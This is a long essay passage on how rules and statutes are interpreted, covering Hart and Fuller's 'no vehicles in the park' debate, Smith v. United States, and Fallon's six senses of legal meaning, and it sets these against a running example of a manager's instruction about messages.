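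Cappelen and Lepore discuss statements and not this order, but how their view would extend to it is fairly clear. On that view, a listener complies if and only if they give the speaker a medium-rare hamburger with ketchup, mustard and not much relish. The meaning of the sentence doesn't have to settle whether handing over a plastic block with a hamburger inside counts as giving somebody a hamburger. If it does count, the waiter has done what the sentence literally requires but not what the customer was asking for. Borg could say much the same, and add that the waiter is relying on a strict standard of liability that people seldom apply to restaurant orders.

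Ordinary reactions don't clearly favour either side. The customer would surely complain "That's not what I ordered", as Searle would expect. But if the waiter insisted that there was a hamburger in there, the customer might have to admit it. Neither side thinks the waiter could work out what to bring from the words alone, so the dispute matters more for deciding what to blame him for than for deciding what he should bring.

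### When the background isn't shared

Waiters and customers usually take the same things for granted, but when two people don't, the listener can sometimes notice and adjust. Kissine (2009), in *Illocutionary Forces and What Is Said*, describes how a listener may revise their idea of what both people accept when a speaker seriously asserts something that both had seemed to reject. People do this more readily when the change is small. Similarly, a new waiter who has counted only eight tables and is told to take a hamburger to table nine can infer that there is another table.

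This works only if the instruction sounds odd to the listener. In another of Searle's cases, he secretly drugs a man's cat, stiffens the man's mat so it sticks up at an angle, and props the cat against it. The owner calls from the next room to ask where the cat is, and Searle answers "The cat is on the mat." Searle thinks his answer is misleading at best and probably an ingenious lie, because he knows what the owner will picture. Suppose the owner now says "Good, leave her there." The instruction is clear and easy to carry out, but it depends on an assumption that only the listener knows is false. The owner has no reason to add anything, so only Searle can correct the mistake.

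An instruction's assumptions can also stop being true. Suppose a restaurant owner tells the staff to take a hamburger to table four at one o'clock every day, because a regular customer always sits there. When the customer moves away, the staff who knew him will stop without being told. A waiter who joined later may keep serving hamburgers to whoever sits there. He can't notice that the reason for the instruction has gone, because nobody told him what it was. The manager's ban on messages could likewise stay in force after the search ended if somebody copied it into a handbook.

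Listeners who come from a different practice are harder to correct. A worker from the instant-lawn firm who takes a job as a gardener may hear "Cut the grass" and start slicing the turf into pieces. Wittgenstein imagines a person who naturally looks from fingertip to wrist when somebody points, and pointing more firmly wouldn't help. He also asks how an explorer in an unknown country could tell that the people there were giving and obeying orders, and answers that we interpret an unknown language by reference to behaviour that humans share. If the people's sounds had no regular connection with their actions, we couldn't say that they gave orders.

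Most differences of this kind are much smaller, and *Communication in the Face of Mismatch* points out that people who understand a subject differently can often communicate about it without difficulty. Such differences can therefore stay hidden for a long time. The difference between the teacher and the pupil stayed hidden when the teacher tested numbers up to 1000, because every answer was right.

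## How standing rules are read: wording, intention or purpose

The teacher discovered the misunderstanding because he was there when the pupil wrote 1004, but people who write rules are usually absent when others apply them. Suppose the office copies the manager's ban into its staff handbook as "No messages in the channel." Three years later, a new employee wants to report a broken printer. The manager has left, nobody remembers the search, and two later managers have reworded the page without asking why it was there, so the employee has little to go on except the sentence.

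Statutes raise the same problems on a larger scale. An American bill normally needs the approval of two chambers and the president, and a later Congress may rewrite part of it, so it is unclear whose intentions would count. Most people who have to obey a statute can't ask its authors what they meant. They also need to know what it requires before they act, because a court may punish them if they guess wrong. Eventually, somebody will have to apply it to a situation its authors never imagined.

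### Three ways to read a statute

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation* describes three theories that dominate the debate about statutes. *Textualists* give priority to the words that lawmakers enacted. If the meaning of those words seems clear, textualists don't let other evidence of the lawmakers' aims change it. They particularly distrust committee reports and speeches, because legislators can plant statements there that nobody votes on. Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia, the best-known textualist, thought it undemocratic for a law's meaning to depend on what the lawgivers meant rather than what they published. But he thought judges should read a text reasonably rather than literally, so that it contains "all that it fairly means".

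*Intentionalists* hold that the reader's main job is to find out what the lawmakers intended, and that evidence from outside the text can outweigh the text. They too appeal to democracy, arguing that courts should carry out the lawmakers' intentions because voters chose those lawmakers to represent them.

*Purposivists* ask what the statute is for. In the standard account, the American legal scholars Henry Hart and Albert Sacks told judges to assume that the legislature consisted of "reasonable persons pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably", to decide on that basis what purpose to attribute to the statute, and to read its words to serve that purpose. No legislator needs to have had the purpose in mind, so it is not a serious objection that real legislators are often unreasonable. But this also means that purposivists can't simply claim to be carrying out the wishes of elected representatives.

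The Supreme Court's decision in *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892) shows how far a purposivist may depart from the words. A statute made it illegal to help a foreigner immigrate under a contract to perform "labor or service of any kind", and a New York church had hired a minister from England. The Court conceded that the words covered a clergyman's work, but decided that the church had not broken the law because the statute's purpose was to keep out manual labourers.

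The hardest problem for intentionalists is that a rule can have many authors. If five committee members can vote for a ban on messages without agreeing on whether it covers private ones, several hundred legislators can pass a law without agreeing on what it covers. The Encyclopedia's example is the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned employers from discriminating because of race. The Supreme Court later had to decide whether employers could voluntarily adopt affirmative action programmes. Some legislators may have intended to ban only hostile discrimination and others to ban any use of race, while many probably had no view. Legislators also sometimes agree on wording because it leaves open a question they can't settle.

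The legal scholars Richard Ekins and Jeffrey Goldsworthy reply that a legislature can have an intention of its own. On their account, all members share a standing intention to change the law when there is good reason to, so when they pass a bill, the legislature intends whatever the bill contains. But they explain what a bill contains by what the legislature intended to communicate. As the Encyclopedia objects, this assumes that the legislature has an intention, which is the point in dispute.

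Even a single lawmaker's intentions can conflict. A lawmaker might want to quarantine everyone with a contagious disease and also want the quarantine to cover people with psoriasis, wrongly believing it to be contagious. A judge trying to follow the lawmaker's intention then has to choose between the general rule and the mistaken application. The general rule seems the better choice, since it would be odd to quarantine people with psoriasis under a law against contagion. But the judge can't justify that choice by intention alone, because the lawmaker intended both.

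### "No vehicles in the park"

The best-known argument about wording and purpose took place in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) was answering the American legal realists, some of whom had claimed that rules hardly control what judges decide. He imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes.

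Hart thought that people could communicate by general words only if each word had some standard instances that nobody doubts. These make up the word's *core* of settled meaning. The word also has a *penumbra* of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard ones but lack others. Somebody has to decide whether a toy car, for example, counts as a vehicle under the rule, because logic alone can't settle it.

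Hart thought judges should decide borderline cases in the light of social aims, not mechanically. A mechanical judge might think of an ordinary car, which runs on land, carries a person and moves under its own power, and treat these features as the definition of a vehicle. That judge would have to ban an electric toy car and let in bicycles, whatever the effect on the park. But Hart denied that using social aims in this way made them part of the rule. He thought it was simpler to say that the rule is incomplete and the judge completes it. He also argued that "even if there are borderlines, there must first be lines": if every case were open to reconsideration in the light of social aims, no rule would control what courts decide.

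He also warned against assuming that a purposive decision is a morally good one. Courts under the Nazis could choose criminal sentences intelligently to terrorise the regime's critics. This seems right, and it applies to the office as well, where a reader who works out a rule's purpose may find that the purpose is bad.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that Hart had misunderstood the easy cases. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) argues that we know at once that a noisy car may not enter the park because we understand what the rule is for. The car has to stay out whether the rule is meant to keep the park quiet or to protect people out for a stroll. The purpose is so obvious that we don't notice we have relied on it. Fuller then supposes that some local patriots want to put a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a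 memorial, and he asks whether it falls in the core or the penumbra.

If Hart puts the truck in the core, the rule bans a war memorial, which seems silly. If he puts it in the penumbra, he has to accept that an ordinary truck isn't always a standard instance of a vehicle. Fuller also complained that Hart treated interpretation as a matter of single words, when judges usually have to make sense of a sentence, a paragraph or a whole page.

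Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks that Fuller's example is better than his explanation of it, because the example depends on words having a meaning that people bring to each new case. Nobody would have thought that the rule might stop the patriots from planting a bed of poppies. The truck is a problem only because, unlike the poppies, it is a vehicle, and we know this before we ask about the rule's purpose. Schauer adds that an American lawyer who knows nothing about corporate insolvency can still understand much of a New Zealand statute on the subject at first reading. Schauer also defends Hart against the complaint about single words, since Hart's argument allows whole sentences to have clear applications.

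This is convincing about language, but it doesn't follow that the truck has to stay out. Schauer distinguishes two ways a clear rule can cause problems. In the first, the words don't settle whether the rule applies. J. L. Austin imagined a goldfinch that met every test for being a goldfinch and then exploded. We wouldn't know what to call it, so if a statute protected goldfinches, nobody would know whether it protected this one. In the second, everyone knows what the words cover, but applying them gives a bad result. The jurist Samuel Pufendorf described a surgeon who broke a law against drawing blood in the streets by operating on somebody in an emergency. The truck is mostly a problem of the second kind, although Schauer admits that some people may hesitate to call a truck on a pedestal a vehicle.

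Hart later conceded, in a 1983 preface, that a legal system could use a rule's purpose or its authors' intentions, as well as its language, to settle which cases are clear. Such a system could let the truck in. Fuller made the stronger claim that law has to work this way. Schauer's own objection to Fuller is that a legal system may reasonably refuse to work this way. Judges, officials and police officers can be wrong about what would be best, and a society may accept some silly results to avoid giving them the power to rewrite rules.

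Part of the disagreement is factual, though neither Fuller nor Hart counted any cases. Fuller believed he was describing what most judges in common-law countries do, but Schauer suspects that Fuller overestimated how often purpose rather than plain wording explains their decisions.

### Two men in a railway station

In Fuller's second example, a statute imposes a five-dollar fine on anybody who sleeps in a railway station. The police bring two men before a judge. They arrested one at three in the morning while he was waiting for a delayed train, sitting upright and gently snoring. The other had brought a blanket and a pillow and settled down for the night, but they arrested him before he fell asleep. Schauer considers this a better example than the truck on a pedestal, which may or may not be a vehicle, because sleep is a physiological state and there is no doubt which man was asleep.

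A judge who reads the statute literally has to fine the passenger and release the man with the blanket. A textualist of Scalia's kind, who wants a reasonable reading, might release the passenger, because most people who hear "He slept in the station last night" will picture a man who spent the night there, not one who nodded off before his train came. The textualist should also release the man with the blanket, because no ordinary reading of "sleep" covers a man who is still awake.

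Fuller easily sees that the statute is aimed at people who stretch out on the benches and keep tired passengers on their feet. A purposivist could therefore fine the man with the blanket and release the passenger. Fuller suggests that the judge might read "sleep" as something like spreading oneself out on a bench or floor to spend the night. He asks whether this reading would violate the duty of fidelity to law, and evidently thinks it wouldn't.

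An intentionalist has to know what the lawmakers had in mind to decide either case. Soames (2007), in *Interpreting Legal Texts*, considers whether they meant to prohibit people from using, or trying to use, a station as a place to sleep, which would give Fuller's results. But Soames thinks it a stretch to assume this. In some versions of the story, the lawmakers gave the matter little thought and accepted the first wording that occurred to them. They might have chosen better words if someone had described the two men to them, but what people would have said is different from what they did say. The same difficulty arises with the manager who never thought about the important customer.

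Soames would let judges make small changes to a law when applying it literally would defeat what the lawmakers were clearly trying to do. In his view, lawmakers implicitly allow this because everyone knows they can't foresee every case. He compares it to putting "roughly" in front of the whole statute. The power has to be narrow, because otherwise judges could rewrite any law they disliked.

Soames and Fuller both think that the man with the blanket is guilty, but releasing the passenger seems much easier to justify than fining him. The passenger loses nothing if the judge reads the statute generously. The man with the blanket could have read it, decided to stay awake all night, and believed with good reason that he was obeying the law. In an 1820 passage quoted in the University of Pennsylvania course notes *The meaning of (legal) meaning*, Chief Justice John Marshall called it dangerous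 to punish an act that a statute doesn't list merely because it is as bad as, or similar to, one that it does. A purposivist can accept Marshall's point by saying that criminal laws also have the purpose of giving fair warning. But then a judge who looks to the purpose has a reason to return to the words.

### Trading a gun for cocaine

John Angus Smith went to Florida to buy cocaine and offered an undercover officer his gun, a MAC-10 modified to fire automatically, for two ounces. A federal statute imposed an extra sentence on anyone who "uses or carries a firearm" during and in relation to a drug trafficking crime. The extra sentence was normally five years, but it was thirty for a machine gun or a gun with a silencer. Prosecutors charged Smith with using the gun, not carrying it. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that offering to trade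 the gun for cocaine counted as using it.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, started from the everyday meaning of "use" and from dictionaries, which define it as "to employ" or to derive service from something. Smith had tried to employ his gun to get cocaine. Congress could have added the words "as a weapon" to the statute, but it didn't. O'Connor also pointed to the next subsection, which lets the government confiscate guns that people intend to use in certain crimes. Several of those crimes involve selling or shipping guns illegally, so in that subsection at least, a person can use a gun by trading it.

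Scalia dissented, also on the basis of ordinary meaning. Somebody who asks "Do you use a cane?" wants to know whether you walk with one, not whether you have your grandfather's on display in the hall. Scalia argued that "using a firearm" likewise normally means using it as a weapon. He accepted that people could say that Smith "used" his gun to get cocaine, just as they could say that he used it to scratch his head. But he accused the majority of confusing how people can use a word with how they ordinarily do. He thought it obvious that a witness who had once sold an old rifle to a collector would not be lying if he testified that he had never used a firearm.

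O'Connor replied that the most familiar use of a thing isn't the only one. She pointed out that the most infamous use of a cane in American history was to beat a senator in 1856. She added that a criminal who scratched his head with a gun would escape the extra penalty, because he wouldn't have used it "in relation to" the drug crime. Scalia answered that, under her reading, a burglar who broke a window with the handle of a gun would still get the penalty, while one who used a rock wouldn't.

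Scalia seems to have the better argument about what people normally mean by "uses a firearm", though O'Connor's point about the next subsection is serious. Scalia replied that the phrase has a wider sense there because the surrounding words are about trade. Both justices say they follow the ordinary meaning of the words, but they reached different answers.

Asking about the statute's purpose doesn't settle the case either. O'Connor argued that guns make drug deals more dangerous even when they serve as payment, because the owner can turn a gun in an instant "from currency to cannon". On that view, the statute is meant to keep guns away from drug deals. But its purpose could also be to stop criminals from threatening and shooting people, and Smith had done neither with his MAC-10. Scalia had raised a similar objection in 1990, in a case about genuine car titles that recorded false mileages.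 When the majority said that Congress wanted to stop trafficking in fraudulent documents, he objected that the dispute was precisely about how broad Congress's purpose was.

An intentionalist could point out that Congress wrote the provision for crimes of violence and added drug crimes in 1986. Scalia thought this showed that "use" had always meant use as a weapon, because adding a new kind of crime would be an odd way to widen the verb's meaning. O'Connor answered that Congress was free in 1986 to use the word broadly and that the statute's structure shows it did. Neither could cite a statement from Congress about trading guns for drugs.

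Scalia's last argument was the *rule of lenity*, which tells judges to resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The majority held that the rule applies only if a statute is still ambiguous after a court has tried everything else, and they didn't find this one ambiguous. This was a harsh conclusion, given that three justices read the statute the other way and thirty years in prison were at stake.

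The Court has since returned to the word "use". According to *Defining "Use" of a Firearm* (1997), the justices held in *Bailey v. United States* (1995) that a defendant uses a gun only by actively employing it. In *Watson v. United States* (2007), which FindLaw summarises, the defendant had reversed Smith's trade by giving drugs for a pistol, and the Court decided that he hadn't used the pistol. The decision fits ordinary speech, since we would say that Watson used drugs to buy a gun. But it is much harder to square with O'Connor's account of the law's purpose, because a gun in a drug deal is equally dangerous whichever side brought it.

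### Can textualists do without intentions?

The cane example is hard to reconcile with Scalia's theory. It works because we can tell what a person who asks "Do you use a cane?" probably wants to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is an inference about what a speaker intends to communicate, and textualists doubt that legislatures have such intentions. The University of Pennsylvania's notes agree with Scalia about Smith's sentence but make the same criticism. According to the notes, it is hard to explain rigorously why bartering a gun isn't "using" it without at least tacitly appealing to what lawmakers were trying to do.

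Scalia's answer was that words can have a meaning for those who read them even if nobody intended to convey it. If the people in a building have agreed that a ringing bell means "evacuate", the bell has that meaning even if a monkey sets it off. Austin, who denied that a monkey could utter the word "go", would presumably have said that nobody had given an order to leave. Scalia is right that the convention gives the bell a meaning, but people need more than the convention to decide what to do. Those who had seen the monkey set off the bell would probably stay at their desks.

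A textualist can fall back on asking what a reasonable reader would take the words to mean if one sensible person had written them. The Encyclopedia regards this as coherent but incomplete. The answer depends on what we suppose the reader knows about the writer and the occasion, and textualists need to explain why one set of suppositions is better than the rest. A textualist who imagined a sensible enough writer would also be hard to tell apart from a purposivist.

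### Is the law what the lawmakers said?

Soames thinks both sides in *Smith* wrongly assumed that the content of a law is the meaning of its words. In conversation, what people say often goes beyond the meaning of their sentences. A doctor who examines a wound and tells the patient "You aren't going to die" means that the patient won't die from this wound, not that the patient will never die. "I used a hammer" leaves open whether the speaker used it to drive in nails, fight off a burglar or hold a door open, and the listener normally works that out from the context.

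On this account, O'Connor was right that the ordinary meaning of "uses a firearm" doesn't exclude trading one, and Scalia was wrong to think that it does. But Congress used the phrase to say something more specific. Soames concludes that, unless the record of its debates shows otherwise, Congress said the penalty was for using a gun as a weapon, so Smith shouldn't have received it.

Soames applies the same idea to *Nix v. Hedden*, in which the Supreme Court held that an import tax on vegetables covered tomatoes. The Court reasoned that tomatoes are vegetables in ordinary language, since people eat them with dinner and not as dessert. Soames thinks the tax could still cover tomatoes even if the Court was wrong about the language and "fruit" has only its botanical meaning. If the lawmakers used "vegetables" to pick out a familiar group of foods that included tomatoes, they said that importers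 must pay tax on tomatoes, even if "vegetables" was the wrong word for them.

The legal philosopher Mark Greenberg objects to a step that Soames shares with many textualists and intentionalists. They start from a claim about language, such as what the words mean or what the lawmakers communicated, and conclude that this is what the statute adds to the law. Greenberg thinks these are different things and that connecting them takes an argument about law. The Encyclopedia, which draws on his work, keeps them apart because judges normally have to decide disputes by following the law, and if interpretation told them only what a text means, they would still have to find out what the law is. The view that the law just is what the text means is a disputed theory of law, which no fact about English can prove.

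Suppose philosophers worked out what it takes for a large group to have an intention, and by their test Congress had intended something that nobody could discover from the statute's words. Whether courts should enforce that intention would still be an open question. Most people would probably say no, because citizens ought to be able to find out what the law is. That reason is about fairness, not how communication works.

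In a later article, *Toward a Theory of Legal Interpretation* (2011), Soames defends the same view. He accepts that law is special in that the author of a statute is often a group, lawmakers try to change behaviour rather than exchange information, and a new law has to fit with many older ones. But he treats these as complications in an ordinary kind of interpretation. He also denies that the content of a law is whatever lawmakers would have enacted if they had known all the relevant facts.

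Soames's account works well for the tomatoes, where the lawmakers plausibly had a definite group of foods in mind, but less well where legislators haggled over wording or never read it. The Encyclopedia cites research by the legal scholars Lisa Bressman and Abbe Gluck which suggests that members of Congress rarely engage with the details of a statute's text. In *Smith*, Soames's evidence for what Congress said is how people ordinarily talk about canes and guns. Ordinary usage is good evidence of what a reasonable reader would understand, but little evidence of what several hundred legislators had in mind, so his conclusion about Congress looks more like a reader's reasonable guess than an established fact.

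Greenberg's objection leaves judges without a method, however. If a statute's contribution to the law isn't simply what it means or what its authors said, something else has to determine it. On Hart's theory of law, the practice that judges share ultimately does so. But American judges agree only on generalities, such as that text and intentions both matter, which doesn't settle what to do when the two conflict. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought instead that the law consists of the principles that best justify a community's legal practices as a whole. A textualist could accept this, but would then have to show that sticking to the words is the best way to find those principles.

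These theories of law disagree about whether the question of the passenger's guilt already had an answer at three in the morning. On Hart's view, if judges share no practice that settles the matter, there was no legal answer until a judge supplied one. Dworkin's view implies that there probably was an answer already, so a judge who fined the passenger could have got it wrong.

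## The view that there are several meanings and no general rule for choosing

Two judges could agree on the dictionary definition of "sleep", the lawmakers' intentions and the statute's purpose, and still disagree about whether the statute means that the passenger is guilty, perhaps because they are using "meaning" in different senses. Geis (1995), in *The Meaning of Meaning in the Law*, distinguished two senses in the U.S. Supreme Court's usage, the conventional meaning of words and their significance in context, and complained that people often confuse them. Geis recommended that the Court adopt linguists' techniques.

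The legal scholar Richard Fallon (2015) doubts that linguistics can settle such disputes. In *The Meaning of Legal "Meaning"*, he finds six senses of "meaning" in legal argument and the same six in everyday conversation. He argues that when they conflict, nothing in the language determines which one people should use.

### One sign, six meanings

Fallon moves Hart's rule about vehicles to private land, so that nobody can blame the difficulties on something peculiar to law. A wealthy owner opens her land to the public as a park, hires a gatekeeper and puts up a sign saying no vehicles are allowed.

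The sign's *literal meaning* is what someone could work out from a dictionary and a grammar book. Read literally, the sign bans cars, but tricycles probably remain among Hart's borderline cases. Literal meaning can also differ from what a speaker is saying, as when a doctor tells a patient "You are not going to die."

*Contextual meaning* depends on common ground, including which cases people expect the words to cover. If the owner has also put up a sign saying "Children of all ages welcome", visitors can assume that tricycles and baby strollers are fine. Lawyers also rely on context when they take "nail" to mean one thing in a regulation for beauty salons and another in a building code.

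People can also be wrong about what their own words cover. They may once have mistaken other metals for gold, but by "gold" they meant the stuff that really is gold. Fallon calls this *real conceptual meaning* and thinks moral words may work the same way. A parent who tells a child "Never be cruel" probably means to forbid whatever really is cruel, not just what the parent currently thinks is cruel. Suppose the parent believes that lobsters feel nothing, and the child later finds out that they feel pain. Boiling one alive would then go against the instruction, even if the parent regularly did it.

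*Intended meaning* is what the speaker was trying to get across. If the owner had been complaining about dangerous cyclists just before she put up the sign, people might reasonably say it covers bicycles. But intended meaning has limits. Even if she also wanted visitors to wear shoes, "No vehicles" doesn't mean "Shoes required".

Suppose somebody in the park has a heart attack, the gatekeeper turns the ambulance away, and the patient dies. The gatekeeper says she did as instructed. The owner never thought about ambulances, but can still answer that no reasonable person would have read the sign that way. The sign's *reasonable meaning* is what a reasonable person would take it to mean.

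Finally, the gatekeeper lets an ice cream truck in on summer afternoons, and the owner never objects. When the gatekeeper goes on holiday, a substitute must decide whether to admit the truck, which families inside are waiting for. Fallon finds it at least plausible that the sign now means "No vehicles except ice cream trucks". He calls this *interpreted meaning*. Its legal counterpart is precedent, which can lead judges to keep an earlier reading even if they think it was mistaken. *Author's Response* (Fallon, 2020) adds the example of baseball's strike zone, which has come through practice to mean something different from the original written rule.

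### "People of good character only"

The owner puts up a second sign with these words. Fallon sets the park in the segregated American South and supposes that the owner, and most people who read the sign, take it to mean that only white people may enter. A Black visitor of impeccable character arrives, and the gatekeeper explains how everyone understands the sign. The visitor replies that the sign requires good character, which has nothing to do with race.

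A patient who thought the doctor had promised immortality would have misunderstood an ordinary English sentence, but the visitor hasn't misunderstood anything. The visitor and the gatekeeper can agree on the dictionary definitions, what the owner wanted and what local people expect, and still disagree about what the sign means, because shared expectations support one reading and the concept of good character supports the other. Both already know the relevant English, so more information about it wouldn't settle the disagreement.

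Fallon notes that Dworkin favoured reading moral words according to the best moral understanding of them, at least in constitutional law, while the legal scholar Lawrence Solum would go by the conceptions people had when the text was adopted. Fallon doesn't say who is right. The choice can matter a great deal, as with the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Almost nobody in 1868 thought that it barred discrimination against women, but if it concerns what equality really requires, it may have done so all along.

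An intentionalist could reply that the speakers' intentions are relevant. The parent wants the child to avoid real cruelty, whereas the owner is using "good character" as a code. This seems right about what the owner meant, but the visitor may need both readings. The visitor has to hold the owner to the words on her sign to get through the gate, and has to rely on what everybody knew she meant by them to complain to a newspaper that the park keeps Black people out. Neither argument involves a mistake about English, so the case supports Fallon's view that people can properly use "meaning" in both ways.

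### The six senses and the manager's ban

The table applies the six senses to "Don't send any messages", on the assumption that the manager wanted the results of the search and was thinking only of the search when giving the instruction.

| Sense | A joke in the channel during the search | A reply to the manager with the results | An alarm about smoke | A note about the printer next month | An answer to an urgent customer during the search |
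|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Contextual | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| Real conceptual | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Intended | Forbidden | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| Reasonable | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Interpreted | No practice yet | No practice yet | No practice yet | Allowed, if others have gone back to posting and the manager hasn't objected | No practice yet |
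| Do they agree? | Yes, where they apply | No | No | No | No |

The literal and real conceptual senses give the same answers because "message" is neither a moral word nor the name of a natural substance. They could differ if the manager had banned "rude" messages and everyone in the office had a mistaken idea of rudeness.

It would be a mistake to choose the answer with the most rows, because the count depends on how the meanings are grouped. Fallon accepts that one could treat intended and reasonable meaning as parts of contextual meaning. The three rows that favor allowing the reply would then become one, even though nothing about the office had changed.

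### From six senses to a choice

Fallon's argument has five steps:

1. In ordinary conversation, people use "meaning" for all six things, and other people understand them.
2. When the six conflict, the rules of the language often don't pick out one of them as the correct one.
3. Anybody who needs a single answer therefore has to choose, and what they need it for will guide the choice.
4. Judges are in the same position. They have legal rules as well as linguistic ones, but in disputed cases these usually leave room for choice, so judges have to rely partly on values such as fairness.
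5. Nobody can foresee everything that would follow from using one sense in every case, so judges should choose case by case.

The first two steps rest on intuition. Fallon asks readers to consult their own sense of English, and says he can imagine circumstances in which he would accept each of the six. He treats "meaning" as a concept of ordinary speakers, which a survey could test, but he offers no survey.

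The third step is easier to accept. An employee who wants to please the boss and a lost driver following somebody's directions will both ask what the speaker intended. A cyclist on the way to the park mostly wants to know whether the gatekeeper will open the gate, so how people usually apply the sign matters more than what the owner intended.

Fallon thinks there is some truth in the objection that people in these disputes don't really disagree. If one person is talking about the owner's intentions and another about the dictionary, each can be right about their own subject. But Fallon thinks the argument will continue after everyone has defined their terms. The gatekeeper still has to let the ambulance in or turn it away, and people will disagree about which sense should decide that.

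### Are all six kinds of linguistic meaning?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Legal Interpretation*, Mark Greenberg says Fallon assumes without argument that the things rival legal theories look for are all kinds of linguistic meaning. This is slightly harsh, because Fallon does argue that ordinary speakers call each of them "meaning". But people use that word for other things too. In *Themes from Fallon*, Solum (2020) gives the example of someone who asks what freedom of speech means for their defamation suit. They want to know whether it gives them a defence, which is a question about legal effects.

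The ice cream truck is the most doubtful case. Fallon mentions another description, which seems more natural, that the sign still applies to the truck but the gatekeeper should no longer enforce it. If the owner grew tired of the truck, she could point at the sign and say "Can't you read?", and the driver would understand her at once. That would be hard to explain if the sign had come to mean that ice cream trucks may enter.

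Greenberg has a broader reason for separating language from law. *Legislation as Communication?* argues that legislation has purposes that ordinary communication lacks, and that it may serve those purposes better if a statute's contribution to the law isn't simply what the legislature communicated. Precedent and reasonableness could then affect what the law requires without being kinds of meaning.

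The objection weakens Fallon's list of meanings more than his conclusion. Even if interpreted meaning isn't meaning, the substitute gatekeeper still has to weigh the words against two summers of practice. But Fallon could no longer say that language leaves the matter open, only that people sometimes have good reason not to follow the words. The objection doesn't affect the "good character" sign example, because what readers understood by the sign and what its words apply to both seem to be facts about language.

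### One meaning made of several parts

Soames, Solum and the legal philosopher Andrei Marmor accept that "meaning" has several senses but think the fundamental one is what a text communicates in its context. In an email that Fallon quotes, Marmor says that Fallon's senses are related to that sense "like parts to the whole", so nobody has to choose between them.

Solum gives the example of the word "Senate" in the U.S. Constitution. Taken literally, it could refer to the Roman Senate, but readers know from the word's literal meaning and context together that it refers to a chamber of Congress. Nobody thinks judges reject the Roman reading on grounds of policy. Solum (2013) also separates what a legal text communicates from its legal content, the rules it gives rise to. On this theory, many of Fallon's conflicts disappear, because literal meaning helps to determine what a text communicates,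 and a judge who asks about legal effects is asking a different question.

The theory explains the doctor's remark well, and it also seems to give a definite answer about the "good character" sign. Soames defines what a speaker asserts as, roughly, what a reasonable listener who knew the words and the context would take the speaker to be committed to. In the context Fallon describes, such a listener would presumably take the sign to exclude Black visitors. Fallon thinks that defining meaning this way may have helped linguists a great deal, but he denies that the language requires everyone else to adopt the definition.

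He also thinks the definition gives little help to a reader who is in doubt. Such a reader can't take an opinion poll of reasonable people, and the poll would probably be split anyway. The reader has to decide which interpretation is more reasonable, and Fallon argues that this decision partly involves values. Soames and Solum can answer that in such cases the text communicates something vague, and judges then have to make it more precise. But they would then be conceding that judges sometimes have to go beyond what the text communicates.

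Some of the dispute is about labels. In an example from Soames that Fallon discusses, men have been assaulting high school girls they pick up after school, so the town makes it an offence for children to accept lifts from strangers on the way to or from school. Susan, a student who is late for work, accepts a lift from a harmless old lady who works in the school cafeteria. Soames thinks a magistrate could defensibly let Susan off by slightly modifying the law to fit its purpose. Fallon would rather say that the law, reasonably understood, never covered her. Susan goes free on both accounts, and Fallon admits that he and Soames may differ mainly over how to describe such cases.

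Fallon's disagreement with Solum has practical consequences. Solum requires judges to stay consistent with what a text communicates, even when filling gaps. Fallon points out that if "No vehicles in the park" communicates a ban that covers ambulances, Solum's judges would have to enforce it. Solum could avoid this by arguing that the context already exempts emergencies from the ban.

Fallon later allows that one could treat most of the senses as contributors to a single meaning, but thinks this would hide how lawyers argue. They use different kinds of evidence to support claims about literal, intended and reasonable meaning. Soames had written that everyone wants to know what the Constitution asserts. Fallon replies that many people who argue about the Constitution also want to know other things.

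For a single speaker with a clear aim, Soames and Solum seem to have the better account. An assistant who realises that the manager wants the search results understands what the manager said, and doesn't choose a sense of "meaning" on moral grounds. Fallon's account is more convincing for the "good character" sign, where the visitor has a fair claim to rely on the words, whatever the owner was using them to communicate.

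### What happens to predictability?

If judges choose a sense of meaning case by case, people may not know in advance what the law requires. According to Fallon, Soames complains that the approach gives judges as many options as possible while keeping up "a semblance of fidelity" to the Constitution.

Fallon wants judges to weigh predictability alongside democracy and the desirability of the result. He thinks hard choices are rare. In its 2013 term, the Supreme Court agreed unanimously on the outcome of 46 of its 72 cases, though its main job is to resolve questions that have divided lower courts. Only about 10% of federal appeals decisions contain a dissent. These figures show that judges often agree, but people who never go to court also need to know what the law requires, and agreement among judges is weak evidence of how easily they can find out.

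A fixed method could also have disastrous results. A rule that judges must always follow the Constitution's original meaning might make paper money unconstitutional. Scalia reportedly said, "I am an originalist, but I am not a nut." If only one judge adopted a strict method, the law would probably become less stable in the short term, because the other judges would carry on as before.

Fallon's main reply is that nobody can avoid making a value judgment, whether once, when choosing a method for all cases, or repeatedly, as cases come up. This is true, but the timing matters. A judge who chooses a method in advance doesn't know whom it will help, but one who waits until the man with the blanket is in court does. In that case, the man could not have found out beforehand which sense of "sleep" would count. The same concern applies to anyone who writes rules for others to follow, including companies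 that write them for AI systems.

Fallon partly answers this concern by saying that judgments about particular cases should usually give way to consistent principles. A judge should only occasionally be so sure of the right result that the principles have to change. That would make decisions easier to predict, though it also makes his approach look more like a rule with exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a compromise from the legal scholar Richard Primus, who suggests different methods for different kinds of constitutional case. One could extend the idea by holding people to the literal words of criminal statutes only when that helps the defendant, and reading everyday errands by what the speaker wanted. People would then know in advance which sense applied, without everyone having to use the same one.

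### Statutes without a speaker

Fallon (2019), in *The Statutory Interpretation Muddle*, uses "meaning" more narrowly, for what an utterance communicates on a particular occasion, though he still thinks the broader uses are legitimate. His argument here depends on who is speaking, not on there being six senses. "Alex was a big help" can mean that Alex was no help at all if the speaker intends it ironically, but a legislature typically has no single intention of this kind.

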